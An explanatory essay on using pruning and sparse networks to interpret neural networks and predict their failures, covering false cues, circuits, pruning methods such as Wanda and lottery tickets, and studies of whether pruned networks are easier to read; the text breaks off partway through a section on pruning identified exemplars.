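# Using sparsity and pruning to find out why neural networks fail

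## Why someone would make a network sparse to see how it fails

A neural network is a program that learns its task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Pruning means removing parts of the network by a stated rule. Most people prune to save memory and computing time. A smaller group of researchers prunes to get a network small enough to understand, so that they can find out why it makes mistakes and predict which ones it will make next.

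The idea of pruning a network to understand it goes back to the late 1980s. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky complained that anyone who looks inside a network sees only "a big pile of goo". They proposed removing the least useful units until a person could state the behaviour of the remaining skeleton as a rule. Networks of that time had tens to hundreds of weights, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion.

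### What a network computes

The basic unit is the neuron. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice of function keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A neuron outputs a number called its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the inputs to the next. The last layer produces the network's answer, such as a score for each kind of animal a photo might show.

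In *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021) write the whole calculation as f(x; w), where x is the input and w is the list of all the weights. Training starts from an example with a known answer. A formula called the loss measures how far f(x; w) is from that answer, and the training program shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times with other examples. Engineers choose the layout and the examples, but training sets the weights, so nobody directly chooses the calculation the network ends up doing.

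Anyone who has a trained network's weights can print them, but the numbers explain very little. An ordinary network is called dense because nearly all its weights are nonzero, and each neuron may connect to thousands of others. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as a web "that no human can easily decipher".

Besides being numerous, the links in a network are hard to interpret because a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied individual neurons in an image classifier called InceptionV1 and found one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a subtle feature common to all three and found none. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents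 25 connections that can't be considered separately. A large weight from a polysemantic neuron to the "cat" score may help the network recognize cat faces, or it may be the reason the network labels a parked car as a cat.

Researchers do not yet know why such neurons form. Olah and colleagues found that one layer of InceptionV1 builds a clean car detector, and the next layer spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs. They call this superposition and suspect that it lets the network use fewer neurons, because cars and dogs seldom appear together and a few shared neurons can represent both.

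### Four kinds of failure

Engineers usually judge a network by its accuracy on a test set, which is made up of labelled examples kept out of training. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toward Transparent AI* that test sets typically don't cover everything a system encounters in use, and that a good score doesn't mean the network has learned an adequate solution. A network with a good score can still have at least four kinds of failure.

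Some errors fall on rare inputs, so they barely affect test accuracy. If one test photo in ten thousand shows an albino wolf, a network that gets every albino wolf wrong loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

Other failures come from a false cue, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't what makes it right. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. For *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), researchers deliberately created this fault by training a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photos, chosen so that every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 more photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten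 of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students said they trusted the classifier, and only 12 named snow as a possible cue. After they also saw which parts of each image had led to the prediction, three still trusted it and 25 named snow. So people with some training can miss a crude fault when they see only inputs and outputs.

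A false cue does no harm as long as new inputs resemble the old ones. When they don't, which is called a distribution shift, accuracy can collapse. The same researchers trained a text classifier (not a neural network, but the point carries over) to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It scored 94.0% on test posts from the same newsgroups but 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects, where guessing would give 50%. A second version, trained after someone removed many of the giveaway words, scored lower on the test posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by test accuracy would have meant picking the version that did worse on the web pages.

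A backdoor is a fault that an attacker plants during training. It makes the network give the attacker's chosen wrong answer when a trigger appears in the input, such as a small yellow square in the corner of a photo. Ordinary test photos don't contain the square, so the test score doesn't reveal the backdoor.

### Pruning, ablation and circuits

A pruning mask is a list of ones and zeros, one for each weight. Multiplying each weight by its entry either keeps the weight or deletes it. The simplest rule is to delete the smallest weights, which takes little computation but can mislead. Mozer and Smolensky trained a tiny network with four inputs, in which the first input always determined the answer and the second and third only tended to agree with it. Averaged over 100 runs, the weights on those three inputs were 3.15, 1.23 and 0.83. Judged by weight size, the second input looks more than a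 third as important as the first. Yet deleting the first input raised the error by 5.36, while deleting either of the others made almost no difference. They therefore preferred to define a unit's relevance as the error of the network without it minus the error with it. Researchers now often use a program to learn the mask by searching for the smallest set of weights or units that still does well on a chosen set of inputs.

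Ablation means switching a unit off to see what depends on it. If only one neuron detects dogs, ablating it should make the network worse at recognizing them. Two common methods are zero ablation, which sets the unit's activation to zero, and mean ablation, which fixes it at its average over many inputs. The two can give different results. For example, a neuron whose activation is always close to 5 carries almost no information about the input, but the next layer was trained with that steady value. Zero ablation removes it and may disrupt the later layers, which makes the neuron look vital, while mean ablation keeps the activation near 5 and has little effect.

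A circuit is the small set of nodes and edges that remains after a network is pruned for one behaviour, and it is said to carry out that behaviour. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, use about the finest grain possible, where a node is a single neuron or channel and an edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes. Sharkey and colleagues list three things that researchers commonly ask of a circuit: it should have no unnecessary nodes, it should include everything that matters to the behaviour, and it should be faithful, which they describe as how closely it approximates the behaviour of the entire network. Finding failures requires a stricter definition of faithfulness, because two mechanisms can give identical answers on every familiar input and different answers on a new one. A circuit is faithful in this stricter sense only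 if it works the way the full network works, and matching answers on a test set are not enough to establish that.

### The case for pruning, in four premises

The argument that pruning can expose a network's failures needs all of the following.

1. Much of a network can go with little loss. Hoefler and colleagues reported in 2021 that the methods of the day made models 10 to 100 times smaller without significant loss of accuracy. But "little loss" is an average over many inputs, and Mozer and Smolensky already had a toy case of what an average can conceal. Their network had to switch on when inputs A and B were both on, or when all four inputs were off. One hidden unit handled the rule and another the exception. Cutting the less relevant unit would leave a network that anyone can describe in a sentence and that is right in 15 cases out of 16. They were content with such a bargain, since they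 wanted rules, and said one may prefer a simple network that is right 95% of the time to a complex one that is always right. Someone who is looking for failures cannot be so relaxed about the missing 5%. Where the losses fall is the subject of "Comparing a network with its pruned copies to find weak inputs and backdoors".

2. What remains is easier to read. Fewer edges certainly means fewer edges to trace. It does not follow that each surviving neuron stands for one thing, and Hoefler and colleagues left it open whether sparsity makes models with millions or billions of weights easier to interpret. The measurements are in the next section, "Choosing what to make sparse, and whether ordinary pruning helps".

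3. What remains works as the full network does. There is an obvious reason for doubt, which is that the pruner has just changed the network. Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2024), in *SPADE*, make this complaint about methods that impose sparsity after training: they alter the network's general behaviour. "Checking that the sparse part speaks for the whole network" deals with the tests.

4. A mechanism that someone can read shows where it will break. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly by the ability to predict what it will do, and they count the prediction of unusual failures among the ways to check an explanation. Gao and colleagues have an example. They read a circuit that judges how deeply a list in computer code is nested by taking an average over the preceding text, concluded that a very long list would dilute the average, and found that the model did go wrong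 on long lists. The details are in "Training with few weights and predicting where the mechanism breaks".

If the third premise is false, the other three don't help, because the weak points visible in the small, clear mechanism belong to a different network from the one the reader wanted to understand.

### A wolf, a dog and some snow

In an invented example, a network decides whether a photo shows a wolf or a dog. Its last step adds up a "wolf" score from 102 features, each of which is either present or absent. A wolf's snout adds 2.0 and snow adds 1.8. The other 100 features are small dog cues, such as a collar, a floppy ear or a patch of brown, and each one present subtracts 0.03. If the total is above 1.5, the network answers "wolf".

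Pruning every weight smaller than 0.1 in size removes all the dog cues, which make up 98% of the weights. The remaining rule adds 2.0 for a snout and 1.8 for snow. On the usual photos of wolves on snow and dogs on grass, the pruned network gives the same answers as the full one. It is also easy to read, and it suggests a worrying failure. Snow alone adds 1.8, which is over the threshold, so a dog on snow should be classified as a wolf.

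In the full network, an ordinary dog that shows 40 of the cues scores 1.8 − 40 × 0.03 = 0.6, and the answer is "dog", so the predicted error does not occur. Each deleted weight was less than a fiftieth the size of the weight on snow, but 40 of them together cancel two thirds of snow's contribution.

The prediction still had some value. The full network does treat snow as evidence of a wolf, and that evidence outweighs the dog cues when few enough of them are in view. A dog half hidden in a snowdrift, showing nine cues, scores 1.8 − 0.27 = 1.53, so the full network classifies it as a wolf. Someone would think of that photo first after looking at the sparse network's two weights, but not after looking at the full network's 102.

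Mean ablation does not fix the method. Suppose the averages come from a collection in which half the photos show wolves with no dog cues and half show dogs with 40 dog cues. The photos then average 20 dog cues, so freezing every cue at its average subtracts 0.6 from every score.

| Photo | Full network | Dog cues deleted | Dog cues frozen at their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow, no dog cues | 3.8, wolf | 3.8, wolf | 3.2, wolf |
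| Wolf on grass, no dog cues | 2.0, wolf | 2.0, wolf | 1.4, dog |
| Dog on grass, 40 cues | −1.2, dog | 0, dog | −0.6, dog |
| Dog on snow, 40 cues | 0.6, dog | 1.8, wolf | 1.2, dog |
| Dog on snow, 9 cues | 1.53, wolf | 1.8, wolf | 1.2, dog |

Freezing the cues removes the false alarm about the ordinary dog on snow, but it creates a new one about wolves on grass and hides the one real error, the dog in the drift. All three columns are the same for wolves on snow and dogs on grass, so a test set with only those cases would not reveal any difference between them.

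Something similar happens in trained networks. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to match brackets. They then simplified the step in which the network picks out the earlier bracket it needs. When they reduced the internal representations for that step to four dimensions, the simplified network gave nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified network often gave different predictions, so someone studying the simplified network would have expected failures that the original didn't have. A different simplification, which forced the network to attend to a single bracket at a time, did slightly better than the original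 on deeply nested brackets and would have made the original look safer than it was. Friedman and colleagues compressed representations rather than pruning weights, so their numbers do not carry over directly to pruning. But their results show the same pattern as the table, with agreement on familiar inputs and wrong predictions in both directions on new ones.

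## Choosing what to make sparse, and whether ordinary pruning helps

There are at least five ways to prune a network in order to understand it. They differ in the resources they require and, more importantly for finding failures, in whether the resulting network is still the same as the original.

| What someone does | What it costs | Does the network under study change? |
|---|---|---|
| Prunes and retrains the whole network | About 12 full trainings to remove 90% of the weights in steps | Yes, throughout. Most weights disappear and the rest take new values |
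| Refits only the last layer, with few weights | One fit of a simple linear model on top of the trained network | Only in its last step. All earlier layers stay as they were |
| Prunes for one input | A new pruning for every input that needs explaining | No. The pruned copy serves only for the explanation |
| Prunes for one task | A search for a mask for every task, and time to read the result | Its weights stay the same, but the circuit runs with all other units switched off |
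| Trains with few weights from the start | A new training, and a network that is inefficient to run | It is a different network altogether |

The figure of 12 trainings comes from *Dimensionality Reduced Training by Pruning and Freezing* (2022), a survey of ways to train networks with fewer resources. A common recipe removes 20% of the remaining weights per round, then retrains the network. Ten rounds leave 0.8¹⁰ = 10.7% of the weights, so getting below 10% takes 11 rounds. The 11 retrainings and the original training make 12.

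*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) refits only the final layer of a trained network, under a penalty that pushes most of that layer's weights to zero. Moakhar and colleagues prune a separate copy of the network for each input. Gao and colleagues train language models with few nonzero weights from the start and then prune them for one task at a time. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and in their sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 remains nonzero. They call such models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy". To prune for a task, they search for the smallest set of nodes that still does the task well under mean ablation of all the others. Researchers can run that search on dense networks too.

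If ordinary pruning for efficiency also made networks easier to read, anyone who compressed a network would get a more readable one for free.

### Two rules for choosing the weights

Most of the experiments below use some form of iterative magnitude pruning, which deletes the weights closest to zero a few at a time. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gave the version that later researchers built on:

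1. Give every weight a random starting value, and save a copy of these values.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the smallest 20% of the weights that are left, by setting their mask entries to zero.
4. Set the surviving weights back to their saved starting values.
5. Train again with the mask in place, and return to step 3 until the network is small enough.

Each round trains f(x; m ⊙ θ₀), where θ₀ is the list of starting values and m ⊙ θ₀ is that list with the mask m applied. Frankle and Carbin tried this on a small network with 266,000 weights that recognizes handwritten digits. With 21% of its weights left, the network learned faster than the full one. Its accuracy peaked with 13.5% left and fell back to the full network's level only at 3.6%. When they kept the masks but drew new random starting values, accuracy began to fall with as much as 21% of the weights left. So the pattern of surviving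 connections alone did not explain the result.

Pruning all the unwanted weights at once takes much less compute, but Frankle and Carbin got smaller accurate networks by pruning in rounds. For bigger networks, resetting the surviving weights to their initial values tends to fail. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) describes a variant that rewinds the surviving weights to their values after k steps of training.

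This procedure has a drawback for someone who wants to understand a particular network. Step 5 retrains the pruned network almost from the beginning, so it may learn to do the task in a different way, which makes it more like a related network than a part of the original.

Large language models are too expensive to train a dozen times, and deleting their smallest weights damages them badly. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed a rule called Wanda that needs no retraining. It scores the weight from input j to output i as

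score = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖₂

where |Wᵢⱼ| is the size of the weight and ‖Xⱼ‖₂ measures how large the input it multiplies tends to be (the square root of the sum of that input's squared values over some sample text). The procedure goes through the network once:

1. Run a sample of text through the network. Sun and colleagues used 128 passages.
2. In the first layer, score every weight.
3. For each output neuron separately, rank its incoming weights and delete the lowest-scoring ones, for example half of them.
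4. Recompute the activations with the pruned layer in place, and do the same in the next layer.

Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.5 and 0.2, and the inputs they multiply are typically about 1 and about 100. The weights then contribute about 0.5 and 20 to the neuron's sum. Magnitude pruning deletes the weight of 0.2, which removes almost all of the sum, whereas Wanda deletes the weight of 0.5. Differences this large occur in real large language models, where a few activations are about 100 times the size of the others.

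Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023. Its average accuracy on seven language tasks fell from 60.0% to 46.9% with magnitude pruning and to 54.2% with Wanda. For the largest model in the family, which has 65 billion weights, accuracy fell from 67.0% to 62.7% with magnitude pruning and to 66.7% with Wanda. The remaining weights keep their exact values, which is useful for studying the original network.

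But Wanda still scores weights one at a time, so it would not have kept the dog cues in the invented wolf-and-dog network. Suppose half the sample photos show wolves on snow and half show dogs on grass, with 40 of the 100 cues present in each dog photo. Snow is then present in half the photos and each cue in a fifth of them, on average. The score for snow is proportional to 1.8 × √0.5 = 1.27 and the score for a cue to 0.03 × √0.2 = 0.013. If Wanda is set to remove 98% of the weights, it removes all 100 cues, as magnitude pruning does, although together they determine how the network classifies a dog on snow.

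### A digit classifier small enough to draw

In 2020, a group of researchers pruned a network until they could draw its whole calculation. The network recognized handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. It had two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, which makes 784 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 × 10 = 26,432 weights, and it got a little over 95% of the test images right. The researchers applied the lottery-ticket procedure until 539 weights were left, about 2% of the total, and accuracy fell to 90.5%.

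The researchers drew the pruned network, which had 539 weights, as a graph of its arithmetic, in which each edge carries a number from one operation to the next. The graph had 963 nodes and 1,173 edges, more than two edges per weight, and they conceded that it was hard to get any insight from it. Even 539 weights are too many to understand if they can only be read one at a time.

The pruned network was also a poor guide to the original's mistakes. Its 90.5% accuracy on the standard test set of 10,000 digits means it made 950 errors, whereas the original made fewer than 500. At least 450 of the pruned network's errors were therefore ones the original did not make.

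The researchers got further by changing how they drew the first layer. Each neuron there connects directly to pixels, so they could show all its weights as one picture, with green for pixels that raise its activation and red for pixels that lower it. Some pictures showed recognizable shapes, while others looked like scattered dots. Because a picture with 784 colored pixels is no harder to look at than one with a dozen, they left the first layer whole and pruned only the other two, to a few times smaller than before. The new network kept about 95% of its original weights, more than 40 times as many as the first pruned network, and was 93.5% accurate. It was also much easier to read than the first, and the graph for each digit now fitted in one clear diagram.

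The diagrams showed that the score for the digit 2 was always −2.39, whatever the image. The network answers "2" when the scores for the nine other digits all fall below that value. It therefore has no way of recognizing a 2 as such, and may well classify a scribble that resembles no digit as a 2.

One reader of the work found a more interesting weakness in the first-layer pictures. Two of the neurons that count against the answer "1" react strongly to the bottom end of a 7, near the edge of the image, even though a 1 also has a bottom end. The dataset's creators shifted every digit so that its center of mass sits in the middle of the image, which seems to explain this. A 7 is top-heavy, so its bottom end lands close to the lower edge, but a 1 is balanced and its ends can't get that far. The network can therefore tell the two apart by how close the ink comes to the edge, without detecting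 their shapes.

If that is right, the network should do badly on digits centered differently, for example by their bounding boxes. Pruning is supposed to produce predictions like this, which specify a distribution shift and the mechanism by which it would hurt performance. Nobody tested this prediction, although doing so would take a few minutes.

The same researchers pruned a network that plays CartPole, a game in which the player pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The network gets four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and rate of turning. In the pruned network, nothing connected the cart's velocity to the output, and it still achieved the maximum score. The pruned network must therefore respond identically to a slow cart and a fast one when the other three numbers are the same. The researchers did not report whether this ever makes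 it drop the pole, or whether the unpruned network ignored velocity too.

Their approach failed on a convolutional network, a common type of image network that slides small filters across the whole picture. They cut one to 187 weights, which left it 80% accurate. The graph for the digit 7 alone still had 1,659 points, because the same weight appears once for every position of the filter.

### Measuring whether pruned networks are easier to read

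Hoefler and colleagues left open whether sparse weights make large networks easier to interpret, and a few diagrams aren't enough to answer that. Several groups have tried to measure the effect in image classifiers, most of them using networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes.

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, counted how many units in the ResNet-50 network correspond to something a person could name. They marked the parts of each image where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared them with regions people had labelled as, say, grass or a lamp. A unit counted as interpretable if the overlap was more than 5% of the total area the two covered. This standard is lenient, but they used it for every version of the network.

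They considered whether pruning would make units easier to interpret by clearing away clutter, harder to interpret by squeezing several concepts into each unit, or neither. They found that it did neither. The number of interpretable units, out of 2,048, stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights remained, and then declined as accuracy did.

Although the total stayed steady, many individual units changed. After Frankle and Bau removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the units that were interpretable in the original network were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still represented the same concept. So only roughly 55% of the originally interpretable units kept their meaning, while the rest lost it or took on a different one. Labels based on the pruned network's units would therefore often be wrong for the original. Frankle and Bau retrained from near the beginning after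 each round of pruning, and they suggested that gentler retraining might preserve more of the original concepts.

von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, got a similar result with a different measure and a different network, GoogLeNet, which is another name for the InceptionV1 that Olah and colleagues studied. Their measure gives a unit a high score if images that activate it strongly look alike, so that a program can tell from examples which new images will do so. The correlation between this score and the share of weights removed was 0.092, which is close to nothing.

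They also noticed a problem with the measure. Some networks that they pruned but did not retrain still scored high with an accuracy of about 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. A unit that responds only to red things is easy to predict, even if the network makes no sensible use of it. So a good score is weak evidence that anyone could understand the network's decisions, right or wrong.

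Other researchers looked at saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's answer. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues are the most optimistic of the group, at least about light pruning, in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025). They trained a small network, ResNet-18, on ten ImageNet classes and removed between 10% and 70% of its weights. Removing 10% to 30% made the maps focus more sharply on the object, but background noise began to return at 50% or more. They also extracted the visual patterns, or concepts, that the network relied on to recognize parachutes. In the unpruned network, these were mostly bright canopies against a clear sky. From 30% pruning onward, canopies increasingly appeared with water, folds of fabric and unrelated textures. At 70%, only the top concept was still strongly related to parachutes.

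These changes barely showed in the accuracy, which was 84.15% before pruning and 83.99% with 70% of the weights removed. Suwal and colleagues judged the concepts by eye and for a single class, so the exact thresholds should be treated as rough, but their results suggest that a pruned network can become harder to understand even when it keeps its accuracy.

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, tested four networks and found that the benefit of light pruning depends on the network. They scored each map by how much of it fell on the object people had outlined in the photo. ResNet-18 had a "sweet spot" at 15% pruning, where both accuracy and the maps improved, and ResNet-50 had one at 25.8%. A third network improved partly at 50%, and the fourth, ViT-B-32, had no sweet spot.

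Their scoring method has a serious flaw for finding failures because it assumes that a good map highlights the object. If a network classifies a dog as a wolf because of the snow, an accurate map should highlight the snow, but it would score badly. Pruning could therefore raise the score either by making the maps clearer or by making them show the network's reliance on false cues less accurately.

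One of their examples also shows that pruning can change the error someone wants to explain. They gave ResNet-50 a photo of a tench, a freshwater fish. The unpruned network answered "sturgeon", which is wrong but also a fish. As they pruned it further, the answer became "chameleon" and then "Komodo dragon", and the maps shifted toward the scales and the pattern of a net. Someone studying the pruned network would find a plausible explanation involving scaly skin, but for a mistake the unpruned network didn't make.

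### Zhang's comparison of pruned and dense networks

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, asked whether pruning makes the calculation behind a decision any smaller, which none of these groups did. Zhang also dealt with a problem that affects most earlier comparisons. Engineers usually finetune a pruned network, training it a little more to recover lost accuracy, so any difference from the original may come from the pruning or the extra training. Zhang therefore gave an unpruned copy the same finetuning and used it as a control.

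The main network was DeiT-III, a vision transformer, which cuts a photo into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of its weights and compared the results at several levels:

| Measure | Dense | Dense, finetuned | 70% pruned, finetuned | 90% pruned, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
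| Average circuit for one class, as a share of all nodes | 15.0% | 0.24 points above dense, in a separate comparison | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| How well the most important neurons separate their class (0.5 is chance) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Advantage of a saliency map over a random map | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The pruned columns are for Wanda. The modularity gap measures how well the weights fall into groups, with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. To calculate it, part of the network is split into 12 groups, and the shares of each group's connection strength that lead outside the group are added up. The gap is the difference between this total and the total for copies with randomly shuffled weights. Pruning doubled the gap at 70% and nearly quadrupled it at 90%, while finetuning alone had no effect. However, having weights that fall into clear groups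 is not enough to make a network understandable.

The circuits told a different story. For each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator", Zhang searched for a small set of nodes that reproduces the network's decision on whether a photo belongs to the class, with all other nodes held at their averages. The search minimizes

error in reproducing the network's decision + λ × (approximate number of nodes kept)

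where a larger λ makes for a smaller circuit. The target is the network's own answer, even when that answer is wrong. This matters a great deal for finding failures. When Zhang used the correct labels as the target instead, the circuits from the 90% pruned network separated their classes with 90.4% accuracy, although the network itself managed only 82.6%. Those circuits had corrected some of the network's mistakes, so nobody could have found the mistakes by reading them.

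Zhang then trimmed the circuits until they all matched their own networks equally well. Circuits from the pruned networks were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger than those from the dense one. Finetuning accounted for only part of this increase. In a separate comparison, it added 0.24 points, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. Magnitude pruning did worse than Wanda, producing circuits 2.12 points larger than the dense network's.

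As a share of the weights left after pruning, the circuits were slightly larger than before. They had about three times fewer weights at 70% pruning and nine times fewer at 90%, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. With or without pruning, 15% of this network's nodes is about 11,000 nodes for a single class, which is far too many for anyone to read.

The finding that pruned circuits are no smaller is firmer than the finding that they are larger. When Zhang fixed a random 10% of nodes at their averages, the dense network kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70% pruned networks about half and the 90% pruned networks almost none. Pruned networks may therefore need larger circuits only because replacing nodes harms them more. When Zhang replaced the unwanted nodes with their activations on other photos instead of their averages, the 70% pruned network trained to copy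 the dense network's answers still had larger circuits, but the difference was no longer clear for its 90% pruned counterpart. Showing the photos sorted by class rather than shuffled also raised one difference from 1.46 points to 6.1, and normalization layers, which rescale activations, can make a pruned circuit look better than it is unless the rescaling is limited. None of the alternatives Zhang tried gave a clear reduction in circuit size.

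Finetuning alone lowered the neurons' ability to separate their class from 0.853 in the dense network to 0.773. The 70% pruned network scored 0.791, so pruning brought some of that ability back. Without the finetuned control, the drop from 0.853 to 0.791 would look like harm from pruning. On an older network, DeiT-B, pruning did make the neurons worse. Zhang concludes that comparisons of this kind need a finetuned dense control.

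A common test of saliency maps also gave misleading results. The tester deletes pixels in the order the map ranks them, and the map scores better if the network loses confidence faster. The pruned networks lost confidence faster, but they also did so when Zhang deleted pixels in random order. At 90% pruning, the maps were barely better than random ones. Suwal and colleagues used a related test, in which a map scores better if accuracy drops more steeply. One of their two kinds of map scored best at 50 to 70% pruning, where the maps looked noisier. The fragility of the pruned networks may explain some of that result.

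To check that the circuits contain what the classes depend on, Zhang restored weights to a pruned network. The network had lost 70% of its weights and had not been finetuned, so all the damage came from the missing weights. For one class at a time, Zhang put back some of the weights that had connected the nodes of that class's circuit in the dense network, about 3 million on average, and left the rest of the network pruned. Pruning had reduced accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring these weights brought it back to 92%. Over all 100 classes, this undid 93% of the damage from Wanda and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning, measured by the probability the network gave to the right class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits, or from random sets of nodes, undid at most 42%. In a stricter comparison, which matched the layer and pruning score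 of every restored weight, restoring weights from the class's own circuit undid 94% of the damage from Wanda, while restoring weights outside it undid 8%.

For someone who studies failures, this is the most useful result in the paper, and it came from circuits in the dense network. Classes with larger circuits also tended to lose more accuracy at 90% pruning, with a correlation of about 0.4. However, adding circuit size to known factors clearly improved predictions of accuracy loss for new classes only with magnitude pruning. These results come from two vision transformers and from methods that remove individual weights after training, so pruning whole units might turn out differently.

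### Why removing weights does not untangle a network

Zhang's suggested explanation is that a dense network organizes its calculation during training, when every connection is available and nothing pushes it to keep different decisions separate. Pruning then deletes weights from a calculation that is already tangled. Neither Wanda nor magnitude pruning uses information about which class a weight serves, so they don't favor a separate mechanism for each class. A network that has few weights throughout most of its training might organize itself differently.

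Results from language models trained that way fit the idea. Gao and colleagues found circuits about 16 times smaller than in comparable dense models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether a proposed interpretation of each weight still holds on ten sets of new data. About 15% of the nonzero weights passed in one model trained with sparse weights and about 10% in another, compared with about 1% in a dense model. Among the weights with the largest effect on the sparse models' predictions, roughly a quarter passed. That is a big improvement, but most of the weights remain unexplained. These results also don't isolate the cause, because nobody has yet run Zhang's proposed comparison of the two approaches on the same vision transformer.

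Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, give more direct evidence that skills are tangled together in a network. They wanted to cut a general network down to a single skill, which would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. To test whether this was so, they trained small networks on an artificial task with two skills. Each skill was to tell whether the number of ones among nine particular bits was odd or even, and the two skills used different bits. They ranked the neurons by how much ablating each one changed the loss on the first skill, and deleted those that had the smallest effect.

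Accuracy on the first skill fell quickly, but a short retraining restored it. They pruned as far as they could while retraining still restored the first skill, and they could often partly recover the second skill too, because the neurons that the first skill needed also supported some of the second. How entangled the two skills were depended on the random starting weights, and in some networks they could be separated cleanly.

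Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, for predicting Python code. They did this once by removing the parts with the lowest estimated importance for that task and once by removing parts at random. After moderate retraining, both versions did equally well. If a random selection of parts can do the task after retraining, a part's survival is weak evidence that the original network used it for Python. They mention that their pruning method was simple and that a better one might separate skills more cleanly.

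They did find a way to pull the two skills apart in the small networks. Before pruning, they trained on the first skill with an extra penalty known as group lasso:

penalty = λ × Σ √(sum of the squared weights of one neuron), added up over all neurons

Because of the square root, shutting down some neurons completely reduces the penalty more than shrinking all of them a little. After 10,000 steps of training with this penalty, they could prune much further without losing the first skill, and they could no longer recover the second at any level of pruning. The remaining neurons were specific to one skill because the extra training had reorganized the network. A map of those neurons would be accurate for the reorganized network, but it would not show where the original network had kept the skill, or which of the original's errors came from the overlap.

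## Comparing a network with its pruned copies to find weak inputs and backdoors

The differences between a network and its pruned copy may be useful, even when the copy's new mistakes make it a poor substitute for the original. If deleting weights changes the answers to only some inputs, those may be the inputs the original only just got right. Without having to interpret any circuits, researchers can prune the network, run both versions on the same inputs and study the inputs where their answers differ.

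### Pruning identified exemplars

The name for such inputs comes from Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* Two networks with different random starting weights disagree on some images even if nobody prunes either of them, so Hooker and colleagues compared groups. They trained 30 unpruned networks and 30 that lost weights gradually during training, and found the most common label for each image in each group. An image is a pruning identified exemplar if

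most common label among the 30 unpruned networks ≠ most common label among the 30 pruned networks

The true label plays no part, so the method also works on images that nobody has labelled. Here is how the rule treats three invented photos:

| Photo | Unpruned networks | Pruned networks | Exemplar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A canoe with a paddle in it | 16 "canoe", 14 "paddle" | 14 "canoe", 16 "paddle" | Yes |
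| A canoe in fog | 30 "canoe" | 17 "canoe", 13 "paddle" | No |
| A crab | 28 "fiddler crab", 2 "rock crab" | 5 "fiddler crab", 25 "rock crab" | Yes |

After pruning, "canoe" lost only two votes on the first photo, which is an exemplar, and 13 on the second, which isn't. The third photo shows a clear change, but it may be an improvement. If the animal is a rock crab, the pruned networks are right and the unpruned ones are wrong.

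*Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (2022) avoids this all-or-nothing step by ranking training examples by how much pruning raises their loss, averaged over several pruning levels. This requires knowing each example's correct label.

Hooker and colleagues' main results are for ResNet-50 on the 50,000 test images of ImageNet:

| Version | Accuracy | Classes significantly affected, out of 1,000 | Exemplars |
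|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Rounded to float16 | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |

A class counts as affected if the change in its accuracy differs from the change in overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Some classes gained, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain. So when overall accuracy drops by four points, accuracy on a few classes can drop by much more.

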